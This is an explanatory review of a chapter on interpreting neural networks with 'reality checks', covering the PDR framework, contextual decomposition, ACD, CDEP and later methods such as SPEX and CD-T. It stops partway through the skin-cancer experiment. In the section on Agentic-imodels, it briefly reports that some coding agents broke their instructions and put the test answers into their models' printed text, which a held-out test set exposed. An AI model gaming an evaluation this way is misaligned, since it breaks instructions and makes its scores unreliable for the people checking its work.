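# "Interpreting and Improving Deep-Learning Models with Reality Checks" by Chandan Singh, Wooseok Ha and Bin Yu

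## What the chapter asks of an interpretation, and the 2019 framework behind it

*Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* is a chapter on how to explain the predictions of neural networks and how to tell whether an explanation is right. Chandan Singh, Wooseok Ha and Bin Yu of the University of California, Berkeley, posted it as a preprint in August 2021, with Singh and Ha as equal contributors. Springer published it in 2022 in the volume *xxAI: Beyond Explainable AI*. Most of the chapter reviews five methods that the authors had developed with colleagues since 2018. Yu worked on all five and Singh on four, so the chapter is a research group's account of its own work rather than a neutral survey of the field.

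A neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by a table of weights, adds constants, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. In a network that sorts inputs into classes, the last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions match a set of labelled examples. The resulting rule isn't written down by anyone, and with millions of weights, people can't simply read the rule from the weights.

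An attribution is a score for how much a part of the input, such as a word or a patch of pixels, contributed to one prediction of a trained model. Scores for single words can be misleading. Suppose a network rates film reviews, and an attribution method gives "good" a score of +1.0, "not" a score of −0.2 and the phrase "not good" a score of −1.5. The two words' scores add up to +0.8, so the other −2.3 comes from their interaction, which is the part of a group's contribution beyond the sum of its members' separate contributions. Singh and colleagues argue that networks predict so well on structured data because of interactions, and that earlier researchers working on attribution had paid them little attention.

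Contextual decomposition (CD) computes scores for groups of features, and its successor ACD arranges the groups in a hierarchy. TRIM attributes a prediction to a transformed version of the input, such as its frequencies instead of its pixels. All three are post hoc methods, which extract information from a trained model without changing it. CDEP penalizes a network during training when its scores differ from those a person has specified, while AWD uses a trained network's scores to learn a much simpler model. One reason to use CDEP is to discourage a network from relying on spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but have no real connection with it. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019), by Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, mentions a classifier for telling huskies from wolves that had learned to detect snow and ignore the animals.

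### The PDR framework

The chapter takes its standards from that 2019 paper, which Singh and Yu wrote with W. James Murdoch, Karl Kumbier and Reza Abbasi-Asl. Researchers at the time used "interpretation" for visualizations, sentences and equations alike, and had no agreed way to decide whether one was better than another. Murdoch and colleagues proposed judging all of them by predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy and relevancy (PDR).

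Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the relationships in the data. The usual measure is accuracy on test data, although an average can hide a much higher error rate for one class. Descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned. Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem. A patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same genomics model, and those interpretations can be consistent with one another.

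The two accuracies correspond to two sources of error. Predictive accuracy compares the model *f* with the real relationship *r*, and descriptive accuracy compares the interpretation *I(f)* with *f*. Scientists usually want to know how *I(f)* compares with *r*, which neither accuracy measures directly. An interpretation may still be useful if either accuracy is low, but Murdoch and colleagues then ask for outside validation, such as a further experiment.

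Their pneumonia example shows how the criteria come apart. Rich Caruana and colleagues had used records of 14,199 patients, with 46 features each, to predict who would die. Their model was a sum of separate pieces:

*g*(E[*y*]) = β₀ + Σ *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

Here *y* is the outcome, *g* is a fixed function that puts the expected outcome on a convenient scale, each *fⱼ* is a curve for one feature, and each *fᵢⱼ* is a heat map for a pair of features. Anyone can inspect these pieces one by one, and when the researchers did, they found that the model had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. Asthma actually raises the risk, but the hospitals had treated every asthma patient in the data aggressively, and the treatment had worked. A hospital that used this model to rank new patients would have given those with asthma low priority.

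The interpretation here was sound, since the model's own curve showed what the model had learned, and it plainly mattered to doctors. Ordinary test accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because held-out patients from the same records had received the same aggressive care. People recognized the problem because they already knew asthma was dangerous. In his doctoral thesis, *Useful interpretability for real-world machine learning* (2022), Singh adds that the data used to measure predictive accuracy must resemble the population of interest, and that patients from one hospital may not represent patients elsewhere.

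Researchers sometimes have to choose between predictive and descriptive accuracy, because a deep network may fit complicated data better than a simple model but be harder to describe. Descriptive accuracy matters most to someone auditing a model for discrimination, while someone looking for better input features may care only about prediction. Murdoch and colleagues prefer a simple model to a complex one with a post hoc interpretation, provided the simple model predicts reasonably well and yields relevant information. One of their examples is a list of seven if-then rules, learned from data on 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, that estimates the risk of a stroke within a year with competitive accuracy. The 2021 chapter keeps this preference for simple models, which fits a little awkwardly with its focus on post hoc methods, though AWD is an attempt to act on it.

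Stability comes before all of this. Researchers should not interpret any part of a model that changes when they make a small, reasonable change to the data or the modelling choices. In a study of brain cells in the macaque visual cortex, researchers fitted eighteen different models and optimized each picture of what a cell responds to over all of them. Choices made during data cleaning can matter too. In *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI*, Rewolinski and Yu (2025) had students clean the same medical dataset under a clinician's guidance. The students' different decisions about missing and inconsistent entries changed the models' performance about as much as random resampling of the data did. Stability is necessary but not sufficient, since the asthma effect would most likely reappear each time the pneumonia model was refitted on resampled records.

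### What the chapter adds

Singh and colleagues keep the three criteria but define interpretable machine learning slightly more broadly, as the extraction of relevant knowledge from a model about relationships "either contained in data or learned by the model". This wording comes from the journal version of the 2019 paper; the January preprint mentioned only relationships in the data. The broader definition includes findings like the asthma curve, which accurately describes what the model learned even though it is a bad guide to patients.

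Because knowledge has to be true, Singh, Ha and Yu reserve the word "interpretation" for the output of techniques that have passed some form of reality check, meaning that the technique "faithfully captures some notion of reality". On this usage, a false interpretation does not count as an interpretation at all. The definition does not make any method correct, so the check has to establish that. But "some notion of reality" is a loose phrase. It could refer to the world or to the inside of the network, which require separate tests.

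The checks differ a good deal in strength. Singh, Ha and Yu describe predictive accuracy as the most common. Another is simulation. A researcher writes down a simple process, generates a large amount of data from it, trains a model until it predicts new cases almost perfectly, and then checks whether the interpretation recovers the process. This comparison makes sense because a model that predicts so well has presumably learned the process or something equivalent to it. The three authors count simulation as a "weaker form of reality check", and only if it captures reality well. In a preprint footnote, they wrote more bluntly that simulation "in general is not reality check". They dropped the footnote from the 2022 version but kept the milder sentence.

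New data or a follow-up experiment provides a stronger check, but the chapter relies mostly on domain knowledge. The authors worked with specialists in cosmology and cell biology and compared the scores with existing knowledge in those fields. They also recommend human studies, in which people perform a task using the interpretations, mainly as evidence of relevancy.

In 2019, Murdoch and colleagues had already recommended most of this list: simulations, comparison with earlier experimental findings, use on a domain problem, and human studies. They also warned that researchers can easily propose novel methods that "do not actually solve any real-world problems". The 2021 chapter repeats this sentence and adds "or fail to faithfully capture some aspects of reality", which is the clearest change between the two texts. The main remedy in both is to try the method on a domain problem.

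The term "reality check" almost certainly comes from Yu and Kumbier's *Veridical Data Science* (2019), although the chapter does not cite that paper. Yu and Kumbier build data analysis on predictability, computability and stability, and one of their headings is "Predictability as reality check". In a footnote, they allow for other checks, such as whether a model recovers known phenomena. Rewolinski and Yu have since explained that the principle is called "predictability" only because its early development focused on supervised learning, where there are labels to predict. For data without labels, analysts can now check a result against qualitative domain knowledge, or by finding the same structure again in held-out data. These checks all test a model or a result of data analysis. The 2021 chapter applies the term to techniques for interpreting a model, where it fits less well.

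### Objections to the checks

A network's predictive accuracy doesn't show whether an interpretation describes the network correctly. Two attribution methods can give opposite scores for the same prediction of the same network, and the network's test accuracy is identical either way. Julius Adebayo and colleagues, whose work the chapter cites as a reason for concern, tested methods that highlight the important regions of an image. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* (Albini, Rago and colleagues, 2023) summarizes their finding that some of these methods depend on neither the data the model learned from nor the model's parameters. A heat map from such a method could look just as convincing for a network with random weights. The PDR framework separates predictive accuracy from descriptive accuracy, but counting predictive accuracy as a reality check on an interpretation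 blurs them again. AWD is a partial exception because it turns the scores into a new model whose predictions anyone can test, though good predictions are evidence for the new model rather than for the description of the old one.

Usefulness does not imply faithfulness either. Albini and colleagues imagine a medical system that predicts a high risk of some disease and cites a high value in the patient's blood test as the reason, though it would have made the same prediction with a low value. A patient who tries to lower the value will eventually discover that the explanation was wrong and lose trust, even if the diagnosis was correct. If the patient never finds out, they will keep trusting a deceptive system, so the explanation would count as a success in a study that measured trust.

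The 2019 paper contains a partial reply. A new method must improve at least one of the three criteria "without unduly harming the others", so it cannot gain usefulness by simply sacrificing descriptive accuracy. But Murdoch and colleagues also concede that descriptive accuracy is very hard to measure and that researchers tend to fall back on hand-picked examples that look reasonable, so this requirement is a weak constraint.

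An interpretation can also be checked against what experts already know. If it agrees, that is some evidence for the method, but the experts learn nothing new about their field. If it disagrees, the interpretation may misdescribe the model, the model may be wrong, or the experts may be wrong, and the check doesn't show which. In the pneumonia case, the model was wrong. A scientist hoping for a discovery wants to find where the experts are wrong, and known facts can't help with that.

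The authors' best way to check a new finding is a follow-up experiment, and a weaker one is the method's track record. The 2019 paper describes a method for finding interactions between genes in fruit-fly embryos, which identified gene pairs with 80% accuracy and then proposed larger groups as candidates. Success on known pairs does not confirm an unknown group, but it can help a biologist choose which candidates to test. That seems to be the most domain knowledge can do for a new finding.

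### Attempts to pin down descriptive accuracy

Liu and Udell (2020) tried to supply the missing measure in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*. They ranked features by importance on 25 datasets, refitting the model and its interpretation on 200 random resamples of the data, and measured how well the rankings agreed. Their first metric is the average agreement between pairs of rankings, with extra weight on the top places. Their second is how often the most common top three features came up. This frequency is an upper limit on the chance of finding the true top three, because no other top three came up more often.

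When models predicted well, the coefficients of a logistic regression gave the best feature rankings for the model as a whole. When models predicted badly, the best choice was boosted decision trees with SHAP, which averages what a feature adds over many combinations of the other features. The result for accurate models supports the 2019 preference for simple ones. But agreement is a flawed measure of descriptive accuracy, because a method that ignored the model and always listed the features alphabetically would get a perfect score.

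Albini and colleagues instead give three formal definitions of descriptive accuracy for classifiers that output probabilities. The weakest requires, roughly, that something in the model justifies each feature's presence in the explanation. Another applies only to classifiers that come with a description of their internal structure. The most demanding draws on argumentation theory, in which reasons support or attack one another. They prove that neither SHAP nor LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction, guarantees any of the three, and their experiments found frequent violations. Their own method satisfies all three by construction. Their results show how easily a popular attribution method can fall short, but they did not test CD, so the results don't change the assessment of the chapter's methods.

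Relevancy has also been defined in different ways. In medical statistics, *Two-step pragmatic subgroup discovery for heterogeneous treatment effects analyses* adopts the PDR criteria but restates relevancy as a description that decision-makers "can reasonably understand". This is less demanding than requiring insight into a problem, because plenty of understandable output is useless.

### Usefulness as the standard, 2022 to 2026

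Singh has been more consistent about usefulness than about any particular method. Singh organizes the 2022 thesis around real problems and their audiences. One part covers short rule-based models instead of neural networks, because Singh prefers to fit a simple model whenever possible. Singh applies these models to decision rules for emergency rooms, where doctors need to understand a rule to use it well.

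By 2024 Singh was at Microsoft Research. In *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024) keep the 2019 definition but state the standard more strongly: the ideal test is whether using an interpretation in a real setting, with people, improves a desired outcome. They give little weight to people's opinions of explanations, because approval may not translate into better results, and they cite a meta-analysis in which explanations ranged from completely unhelpful to very useful. That reasoning counts against the chapter's example of a human study, which has people rate how much they trust a model's predictions.

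Correctness still matters in the 2024 paper. A language model can explain itself in fluent sentences, and Singh and colleagues list hallucination, meaning incorrect or baseless explanations, first among the new challenges. Explanations that the model generates after it has answered are especially prone to it. One option they describe for testing without human subjects is to check whether an explanation of a function lets a reader simulate what the function does. This is effectively a test of descriptive accuracy, though they don't call it that.

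Since then the disagreement has been partly about whose practical task should count. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) argues for human understanding, proposing that language models have a "teaching mode" that helps people keep up with concepts that may be beyond them. A task that a machine finishes on its own would be poor evidence that people had kept up. Rewolinski and Yu also keep a person in charge of the checking. They say analysts who use AI should ask several systems the same question, reword it to see whether the answer holds, and verify the output against trusted outside sources.

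In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue that if AI agents will do most data analysis, interpretable models should be easy for agents to read. They had coding agents repeatedly write new kinds of predictive model, and scored each attempt on its predictions across 65 datasets and on its interpretability. For interpretability, they tested whether a language model, seeing only the printed text of the fitted model, could answer quantitative questions about its behaviour, such as what it predicts for a given input. The best conventional predictor passed 17% of the interpretability tests. HingeEBM, one of the new models, predicted nearly as well and passed 71%.

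The case for judging by practical tasks rests on a later test. Singh and colleagues gave four AI agents a package of the new models and had them analyse 13 datasets for which experts had already written reference analyses. The agents' scores rose by 8% to 73%, with the weaker agents gaining most. Pointing the agents to older interpretability packages in the same words helped much less, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the gain. A language model did the grading, which they list as a limitation, though it could compare the agents' analyses with the experts'.

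But the same paper also reports that some of the coding agents wrote models whose printed text contained the answers to the interpretability tests, although their instructions forbade it. These models would have passed as interpretable if their scores had not fallen on a separate set of 157 tests that were not used in the search.

HingeEBM helped the agents partly by listing one coefficient per feature. On a mortgage dataset, this list brought out a small effect of gender and raised one agent's average score from 4.6 to 8.6 out of 10. But the model predicts with a more complicated set of bent lines and prints a single slope in place of each, so the more useful display describes the model less exactly. The authors say it is unclear whether people would find such displays interpretable.

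## Scoring groups of features with CD and ACD, 2018 to 2019

A method that gives each word a single score has to include the effects of interactions between words in those scores. Occlusion, for example, blanks out a word and records how much the prediction changes. Blanking out "interesting" in "not interesting" makes the phrase less negative, so occlusion gives "interesting" a negative score, as Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*.

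Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, found the same problem in Yelp reviews. The phrase "used to be my favorite" is negative, although "favorite" has a strongly positive weight in a simple linear model. Four earlier attribution methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. Their method, CD, scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, which is roughly how a person would explain it.

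### How CD splits a prediction

CD follows a chosen group of features through the network. At every layer, it splits the output into the sum of β, the group's contribution, and γ, which is everything else, including interactions between the group and the rest of the input. At the start, β contains the group's input values and γ contains the other inputs. At the end, the group's score for a class is β, the part of that class's logit that CD credits to the group.

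In a linear layer with weights *W* and an added constant *b*, the bias, CD can multiply β and γ by the weights separately. The bias doesn't belong to either, so CD divides it in proportion to the sizes of the two results:

βᵢ = *W*βᵢ₋₁ + |*W*βᵢ₋₁| / (|*W*βᵢ₋₁| + |*W*γᵢ₋₁|) · *b*

The rule for γ is the same with the two parts swapped. Many networks then apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. CD applies it to β alone and puts the remainder in γ:

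βᵢ = ReLU(βᵢ₋₁)

γᵢ = ReLU(βᵢ₋₁ + γᵢ₋₁) − ReLU(βᵢ₋₁)

For example, a hidden unit with weights 2 and −1, a bias of 0.3 and a ReLU outputs 2 − 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 when both inputs are 1. The first input contributes 2 plus two thirds of the bias, so it scores 2.2. The second contributes −1 plus the other third, or −0.9, which the ReLU turns into 0. Together, the two inputs contribute 1 plus the whole bias, so the pair scores 1.3. The interaction is therefore 1.3 − 2.2 − 0 = −0.9.

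The second input lowers the output, but its own score is 0. Its effect appears only in the interaction, so someone who looked only at the individual scores would think it did nothing.

The size of the interaction also depends on the rule. Murdoch, Liu and Yu had designed CD for LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time and use multiplication to control how much they retain. When an LSTM multiplies two numbers that each have a β part and a γ part, CD assigns the products that come only from the phrase to β and the mixed products to γ. For nonlinear functions, it averages each part's effect over every order in which the parts could be added. If we apply that averaging to the hidden unit above, with the bias divided as before, the inputs score 1.75 and −0.45. These add up to 1.3, so the interaction is zero.

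Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, adopted the newer ReLU rule when they extended CD to image networks, because the averaging had produced unrealistically large scores in parts of the image that should not have affected the prediction. The new heat maps looked more sensible. Checking heat maps this way is reasonable for debugging a method, but it relies on people already knowing what a good explanation looks like. Under both rules, β and γ add up to the output as required, so this requirement doesn't determine how large an interaction is. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) also lists the division of credit between a phrase and its interactions as a source of error in CD.

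### Growing groups with ACD

A 20-word sentence contains 210 phrases of consecutive words, and an image contains far more possible patches. Agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD) chooses which of these groups to show. It scores every feature separately, then adds the highest-scoring group to a hierarchy, along with any others that score nearly as high. It creates larger candidates by attaching one neighbouring word or image patch to each group it added, ranks them by interaction score, and repeats the selection.

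The chapter illustrates this with the phrase "not very good". ACD first joins "very" to "good", which gives a strongly positive phrase, and then adds "not", which makes the whole phrase negative.

The interaction score in this search is cruder than the one in the worked example. It is the candidate's score minus the score of the group it grew from, without subtracting the new feature's own score. The hierarchy therefore depends partly on where ACD starts. For the hidden unit above, the pair would get −0.9 if ACD started from the first input and 1.3 if it started from the second.

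Singh, Murdoch and Yu used ACD to look for the causes of particular predictions. An image network recognized a hockey puck in one photograph, but "puck" scored higher than the other leading classes only after ACD had merged the patch containing the puck with one containing a player's skates. They concluded that the network had learned to treat skates as strong evidence for a puck. If the scores are right, this would be useful to know before using the network on pictures without skates.

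### Sensible phrases and a small human study

Most of the early evidence for CD comes from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of film reviews in which people have rated individual phrases as well as whole reviews. Murdoch, Liu and Yu looked for long phrases whose sentiment was the opposite of the review's, and tested how well each method separated the positive phrases from the negative ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, CD scored 0.74, while the best earlier method scored 0.61. Integrated gradients, which adds up the network's sensitivity to each word along a path from a blank input to the real one, scored 0.33. CD also gave clearly different interaction scores to negated praise, such as "isn't very interesting", and negated criticism, such as "isn't a bad film".

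Singh, Ha and Yu present a list of top-scoring phrases as a reality check. The researchers ran ACD on every sentence in SST's validation set and averaged each phrase's scores. The positive phrases include "pleasurable" and "great fun", and the negative ones include "grotesque" and "bleak and desperate". These are sensible, but anyone could compile a similar list from the human ratings without looking at a network. The list shows that the scores are plausible, and it would probably have exposed a badly broken method, but it can't show that the network used those phrases in the way the scores indicate.

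The human study is a better test because the correct answer depends on the network. Eleven graduate students from the authors' university, all of whom had taken a machine-learning class, looked at explanations from two models and chose the model they thought was more accurate. One model was trained normally, and the other was a copy with some of its weights randomly shuffled. The datasets were SST, MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (photographs of many kinds of object).

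| Dataset | Weights shuffled | Accuracy before and after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 25% | 85.8% and 79.8% | Only ACD and CD beat chance |
| MNIST | 25% | 97.7% and 79.6% | ACD did about as well as the other methods |
| ImageNet | 0.8% | 42.8% and 32.3% | Only ACD beat chance |

Each question used two examples, one that only the first model classified correctly and one that only the second did, so the students couldn't pick the model with more correct answers. On SST, ACD did significantly better than integrated gradients and occlusion but not significantly better than CD, so the group scores may have helped more than the hierarchy. The chapter reports that ACD substantially outperformed the other methods on ImageNet, but omits the original paper's caveat that these gaps were only "statistically suggestive", with p-values between 0.07 and 0.15.

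The sample was also very small, because each student made only three comparisons per method and dataset. Each score is therefore based on 33 answers about the same three sets of examples. If all the students had guessed, a score nine percentage points away from 50% would not have been unusual. A network with randomized weights is also easy to tell from a trained one, because shuffling the weights damages the network in ways that ordinary training doesn't, which may make its explanations look messy. In practice, people are more likely to compare two properly trained models, or to ask whether an accurate model relies on a spurious feature.

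The students also ranked the four methods by how much each helped them trust a model, and ACD did best on SST and ImageNet. But they saw only the better model's correct predictions, so a method that made people trust every model more, including bad ones, could have ranked just as high.

### Sanity checks and debugging tests

The study does suggest that ACD's explanations change when the weights change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this property directly, without human judges. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once, progressively, or one layer at a time, and compared the explanations before and after. A method failed if its explanations hardly changed. In a second test, which *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes, they compared a normal network with one trained on shuffled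 labels.

Even the results of these tests depend on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight test on images of several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed the modified one. So failing a test is a reason to investigate a method further, and passing on one dataset is fairly weak evidence in its favour.

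Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked whether attributions help people find faulty models. They trained one network on pictures of birds against sky and dogs against bamboo forest. The network distinguished sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. The attribution methods highlighted the backgrounds, so in this case the explanations identified a real fault.

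People made less use of the attributions than one might hope. In a separate task, 54 participants acted as quality testers and rated from 1 to 5 whether a company should sell a dog-breed classifier, after seeing images with the model's predictions and attributions. They firmly rejected models with mislabelled training data or re-initialized weights, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. They were less certain about models that relied on a spurious background, and some still recommended them even though most said that the attribution had highlighted an unexpected part of the image.

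The fifteen attribution methods in that paper did not include CD or ACD, so its results don't show that ACD would fail. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues also note that people might rely less on predictions in a task where they can't recognize the right answer. The ACD study had the advantage that its paired examples made the predictions uninformative, but it therefore couldn't show whether people would use ACD when they could also rely on predictions, as they normally can.

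Singh, Murdoch and Yu's other quantitative test used adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image that make a network give the wrong answer. They compared the order in which ACD added pixels to its hierarchy before and after each of five kinds of attack on MNIST. The average correlations between the two orders were 0.59 to 0.76, compared with 0.13 to 0.26 when they used occlusion scores in place of CD scores.

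They took this as evidence that ACD captures fundamental features of an image and ignores noise. The stability is real, but it's hard to say how much of it is desirable. The network changed its answer after each attack, so something in its computation must have changed. A faithful explanation should show that change, because one that stayed exactly the same would leave out the reason for the error.

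### The problem of context

CD is supposed to isolate what a phrase contributes alone, but Jin and colleagues argue that neither CD nor ACD does so. They propose that a phrase's score should stay the same when the words around it change, a property they call context independence. They argue that without this property, we can't measure what two phrases gain by being combined. The averaging rule in the original CD uses γ to calculate β, and γ depends on the other words. ACD's ReLU rule avoids this, but how ACD divides the bias still depends on γ.

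In the hidden unit, if the second input rises from 1 to 4, the first input's share of the bias falls from 0.2 to 0.1, so its score falls from 2.2 to 2.1 even though the first input hasn't changed. The difference is small here, but a deep network divides a bias at every layer.

Jin and colleagues proposed sampling and occlusion (SOC) instead. SOC uses a language model to replace the words near a phrase with plausible alternatives, blanks out the phrase in each version, and averages the change in the prediction. They compared the methods' phrase scores with SST's human ratings, using an LSTM and BERT, a 2018 language model built on the newer transformer design. As a simple baseline, they also fed the phrase to the network without the rest of the sentence.

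| Method | Correlation with human ratings, LSTM | Correlation with human ratings, BERT |
|---|---|---|
| CD | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| ACD | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Phrase without its sentence | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| SOC | 0.56 | 0.66 |

CD and ACD did poorly, since the simple baseline beat both of them on both networks. But the comparison has the same weakness as the list of top phrases, because it measures agreement with human readers, and a network may not process phrases as people do. The mathematical criticism is stronger because it doesn't depend on the ratings. It shows that a CD score is not purely the phrase's own contribution, although someone explaining one particular sentence may not mind if the score reflects that sentence. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that context independence brings their method closer to describing a model's general behaviour.

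### Transformers and large language models

The large language models that followed are transformers, and the original CD had no rule for their main component, the attention head. For each word, an attention head compares a "query" with the "keys" of other words and uses the results to take a weighted average of their "values". *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, by Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, including Yu (2024), added a rule for attention heads. Its method, CD-T, calculates β from only the β parts of the queries, keys and values, and assigns the rest of the head's output to γ.

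CD-T scores the effect of one attention head on another, or on the output, instead of scoring input words. It uses these scores to find a circuit, a small part of the network that performs a particular task. Researchers had already identified circuits by hand for three standard tasks. CD-T ranked the heads in those circuits above other heads with an average score of 97%, where 50% would be chance. It took seconds, while an earlier automated method called ACDC often took hours.

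Hsu and colleagues then disabled everything outside each circuit and measured how much of the model's performance remained. This is stronger evidence of descriptive accuracy than a list of sensible phrases, because it tests the network's behaviour directly. The CD-T circuits could match the full model's performance with fewer heads than circuits found by EAP, a faster method, needed. Circuits found by hand still did better than CD-T circuits of the same size. CD-T's ranking ignores whether a head helps or hinders the task, and the experiments covered only attention heads.

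Another group at Berkeley, again including Yu, returned to interactions between input words but abandoned CD's layer-by-layer rules. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, treat the model as a black box. They mask different combinations of words, record the outputs, and fit a formula that predicts the output for any combination:

*f*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^|*S*∩*T*| *F*(*T*)

Here *S* is the set of masked words, the sum runs over sets of words *T*, and *F*(*T*) measures the importance of each set. If the words' effects added up, *F*(*T*) would be zero for every set of two or more. The full formula has 2ⁿ terms for *n* words, which is too many to calculate, but SPEX assumes that only a few matter. It finds them with techniques from error-correcting codes, which recover a message from a noisy signal. Earlier interaction methods could handle about 20 features, and SPEX can handle about 1,000.

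To test SPEX, Kang and colleagues masked new random combinations of words and checked how well the formula predicted the model's outputs. On long inputs, it did up to 20% better than methods that score each word separately. This test directly measures descriptive accuracy, which the early work on CD did not do. However, it does so only for masked text, which can be quite unlike a model's normal input.

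SPEX can also find groups that ACD would miss, because ACD grows phrases only by adding neighbouring words. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini usually gave the wrong answer to a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people. SPEX traced part of the error to an interaction between both uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which are scattered through the prompt. This interaction suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

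SPEX needs around 20,000 runs of the model to explain an input with 100 features. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of runs about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They found that when a large group of features matters, its subgroups usually matter too, and they used decision trees to exploit this pattern. The finding lends some support to ACD's strategy of building large groups from small ones, although the evidence came from only two tasks. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) simplifies the procedure further by reading the interaction scores directly from the trees.

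In AIhub's *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026), the researchers behind SPEX write that "reality-checked interpretability methods" must be able to capture influential interactions. But it is still difficult to check whether an interaction makes sense to people. Kang and colleagues compared SPEX's results with sentences that annotators had marked as necessary for answering a question, and SPEX recovered more of them than competing methods did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) accepts the evidence that SPEX describes models more accurately, but points out that the annotators didn't mark how the pieces of text combine. Agreement with the annotators shows that SPEX found the right sentences, but not whether it found the right interactions between them.

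## Training a network on its explanations with CDEP, 2019 to 2020, and later tests

CD and ACD describe a trained network without changing it. If they reveal a fault, such as reliance on a spurious feature, someone still has to correct it. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020) argued in *Interpretations are Useful* that an explanation should both give insight into a model and suggest an action, and that too many methods give only insight. Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), simultaneously trains a network to predict correctly and to have CD scores that match what a person already knows.

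### Adding explanations to the training objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the prediction error small. CDEP looks for weights that make this sum small:

prediction error + λ · Σ |β(*xᵢ*, *S*) − *t*(*xᵢ*, *S*)|

The second term, the explanation error, compares the CD score β with a target score *t* for each example *xᵢ* and each feature group *S* that someone has chosen to control. The number λ sets the weight of this error. If the target for a group is zero, any credit that CD gives the group increases the sum, so training pushes that credit down.

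The user supplies the targets, so all the knowledge CDEP adds comes from outside the network, and CDEP cannot check whether a target is right. People can mark the irrelevant part of every image by hand, but finding it automatically with a simple rule is much quicker. Because CD scores groups of features, a user can also set low importance as the target for single pixels without constraining larger patches.

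Earlier researchers had penalized gradients, which measure how sensitive a prediction is to each input. RRR, short for "right for the right reasons", penalizes the squared gradients of features that a person has marked as irrelevant. Expected gradients, a method related to integrated gradients, averages over many reference inputs. A gradient is a derivative, so training on it requires second derivatives, and the computer must store activations and gradients for every layer. CD computes its scores in a forward pass, much as the network computes its prediction, so training on them needs only first derivatives. Researchers can also freeze the early layers of a network and train only the later ones.

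Singh and colleagues write in the chapter that CDEP is often orders of magnitude faster and more memory-efficient than recent gradient methods. Rieger and colleagues measured no such advantage on a small digit network. One pass through the training data took 17.1 seconds with CDEP, 17.8 with expected gradients, 11.2 with RRR and 4.7 with no penalty, and CDEP used the most memory of the four. According to the CDEP paper, the large savings come from freezing the network's early layers.

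### Digits, film reviews and court records

In ColorMNIST, the colour of each handwritten digit in the training set identifies its class. The test set has the same shapes with the colours inverted, so a network that relies on colour scores below the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. Because a single pixel can show colour but not shape, Rieger and colleagues penalized the CD scores of sampled single pixels to push the network towards using groups of pixels.

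DecoyMNIST is easier. A grey patch in one corner of the image indicates the class during training, and the patch never overlaps the digit.

| Test accuracy | No penalty | CDEP | RRR | Expected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST | 0.2% | 31.0% | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| DecoyMNIST | 60.1% | 97.2% | 99.0% | 97.8% |

Only CDEP beat chance on ColorMNIST, and its accuracy was still only 31%. Expected gradients reached chance, 10%, only when the penalty was strong enough to make the network give the same answer for every image. The statement in the text that CDEP "can partially divert the network's focus" is more accurate than the caption of the results table, according to which CDEP removes the colour bias. The task is also artificial, since converting the images to a single colour channel would solve it, as the CDEP paper acknowledges.

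The chapter presents ColorMNIST under the suitably cautious heading "Towards reality check", but it leaves out DecoyMNIST, where the older methods did as well as CDEP. On these two datasets, CDEP has an advantage only where the spurious feature and the real one occupy the same pixels.

Rieger and colleagues also planted spurious words in the SST film reviews. In one version, "she" appeared only in positive training reviews and "he" only in negative ones. These pronouns occurred in about 2% of the sentences, and CDEP raised accuracy on test sentences that contained them from 64.2% to 78.0%. When every training sentence contained a spurious word that indicated its label, CDEP raised accuracy on clean test sentences from 56.6% to 75.4%.

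The COMPAS experiment used the penalty in the opposite direction. The task is to predict which criminal defendants will reoffend within two years. Rieger and colleagues set the targets to make race and its interactions matter more, hoping the network would learn how the other features relate to race. They measured the "wrongful conviction rate", the share of people who did not reoffend but whom the model would have recommended for incarceration. With CDEP, it fell from 0.47 to 0.39 for black defendants and from 0.22 to 0.20 for white defendants, so the rate for black defendants was still almost twice as high. Accuracy stayed about the same. Hiding race from the network instead gave rates of 0.44 for black defendants and 0.23 for white defendants.

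### Skin cancer and two sets of results

The skin-cancer experiment is closer to a real problem because the spurious feature was already in the data. In images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), about half of the benign lesions have a coloured patch beside them, and none of the cancerous lesions do. A network can learn that a patch means "benign", which doesn't help diagnose a patient without one. Rieger and colleagues divided each image into segments, selected those whose colour was far from a typical light skin tone, and set the target scores for those segments to zero.

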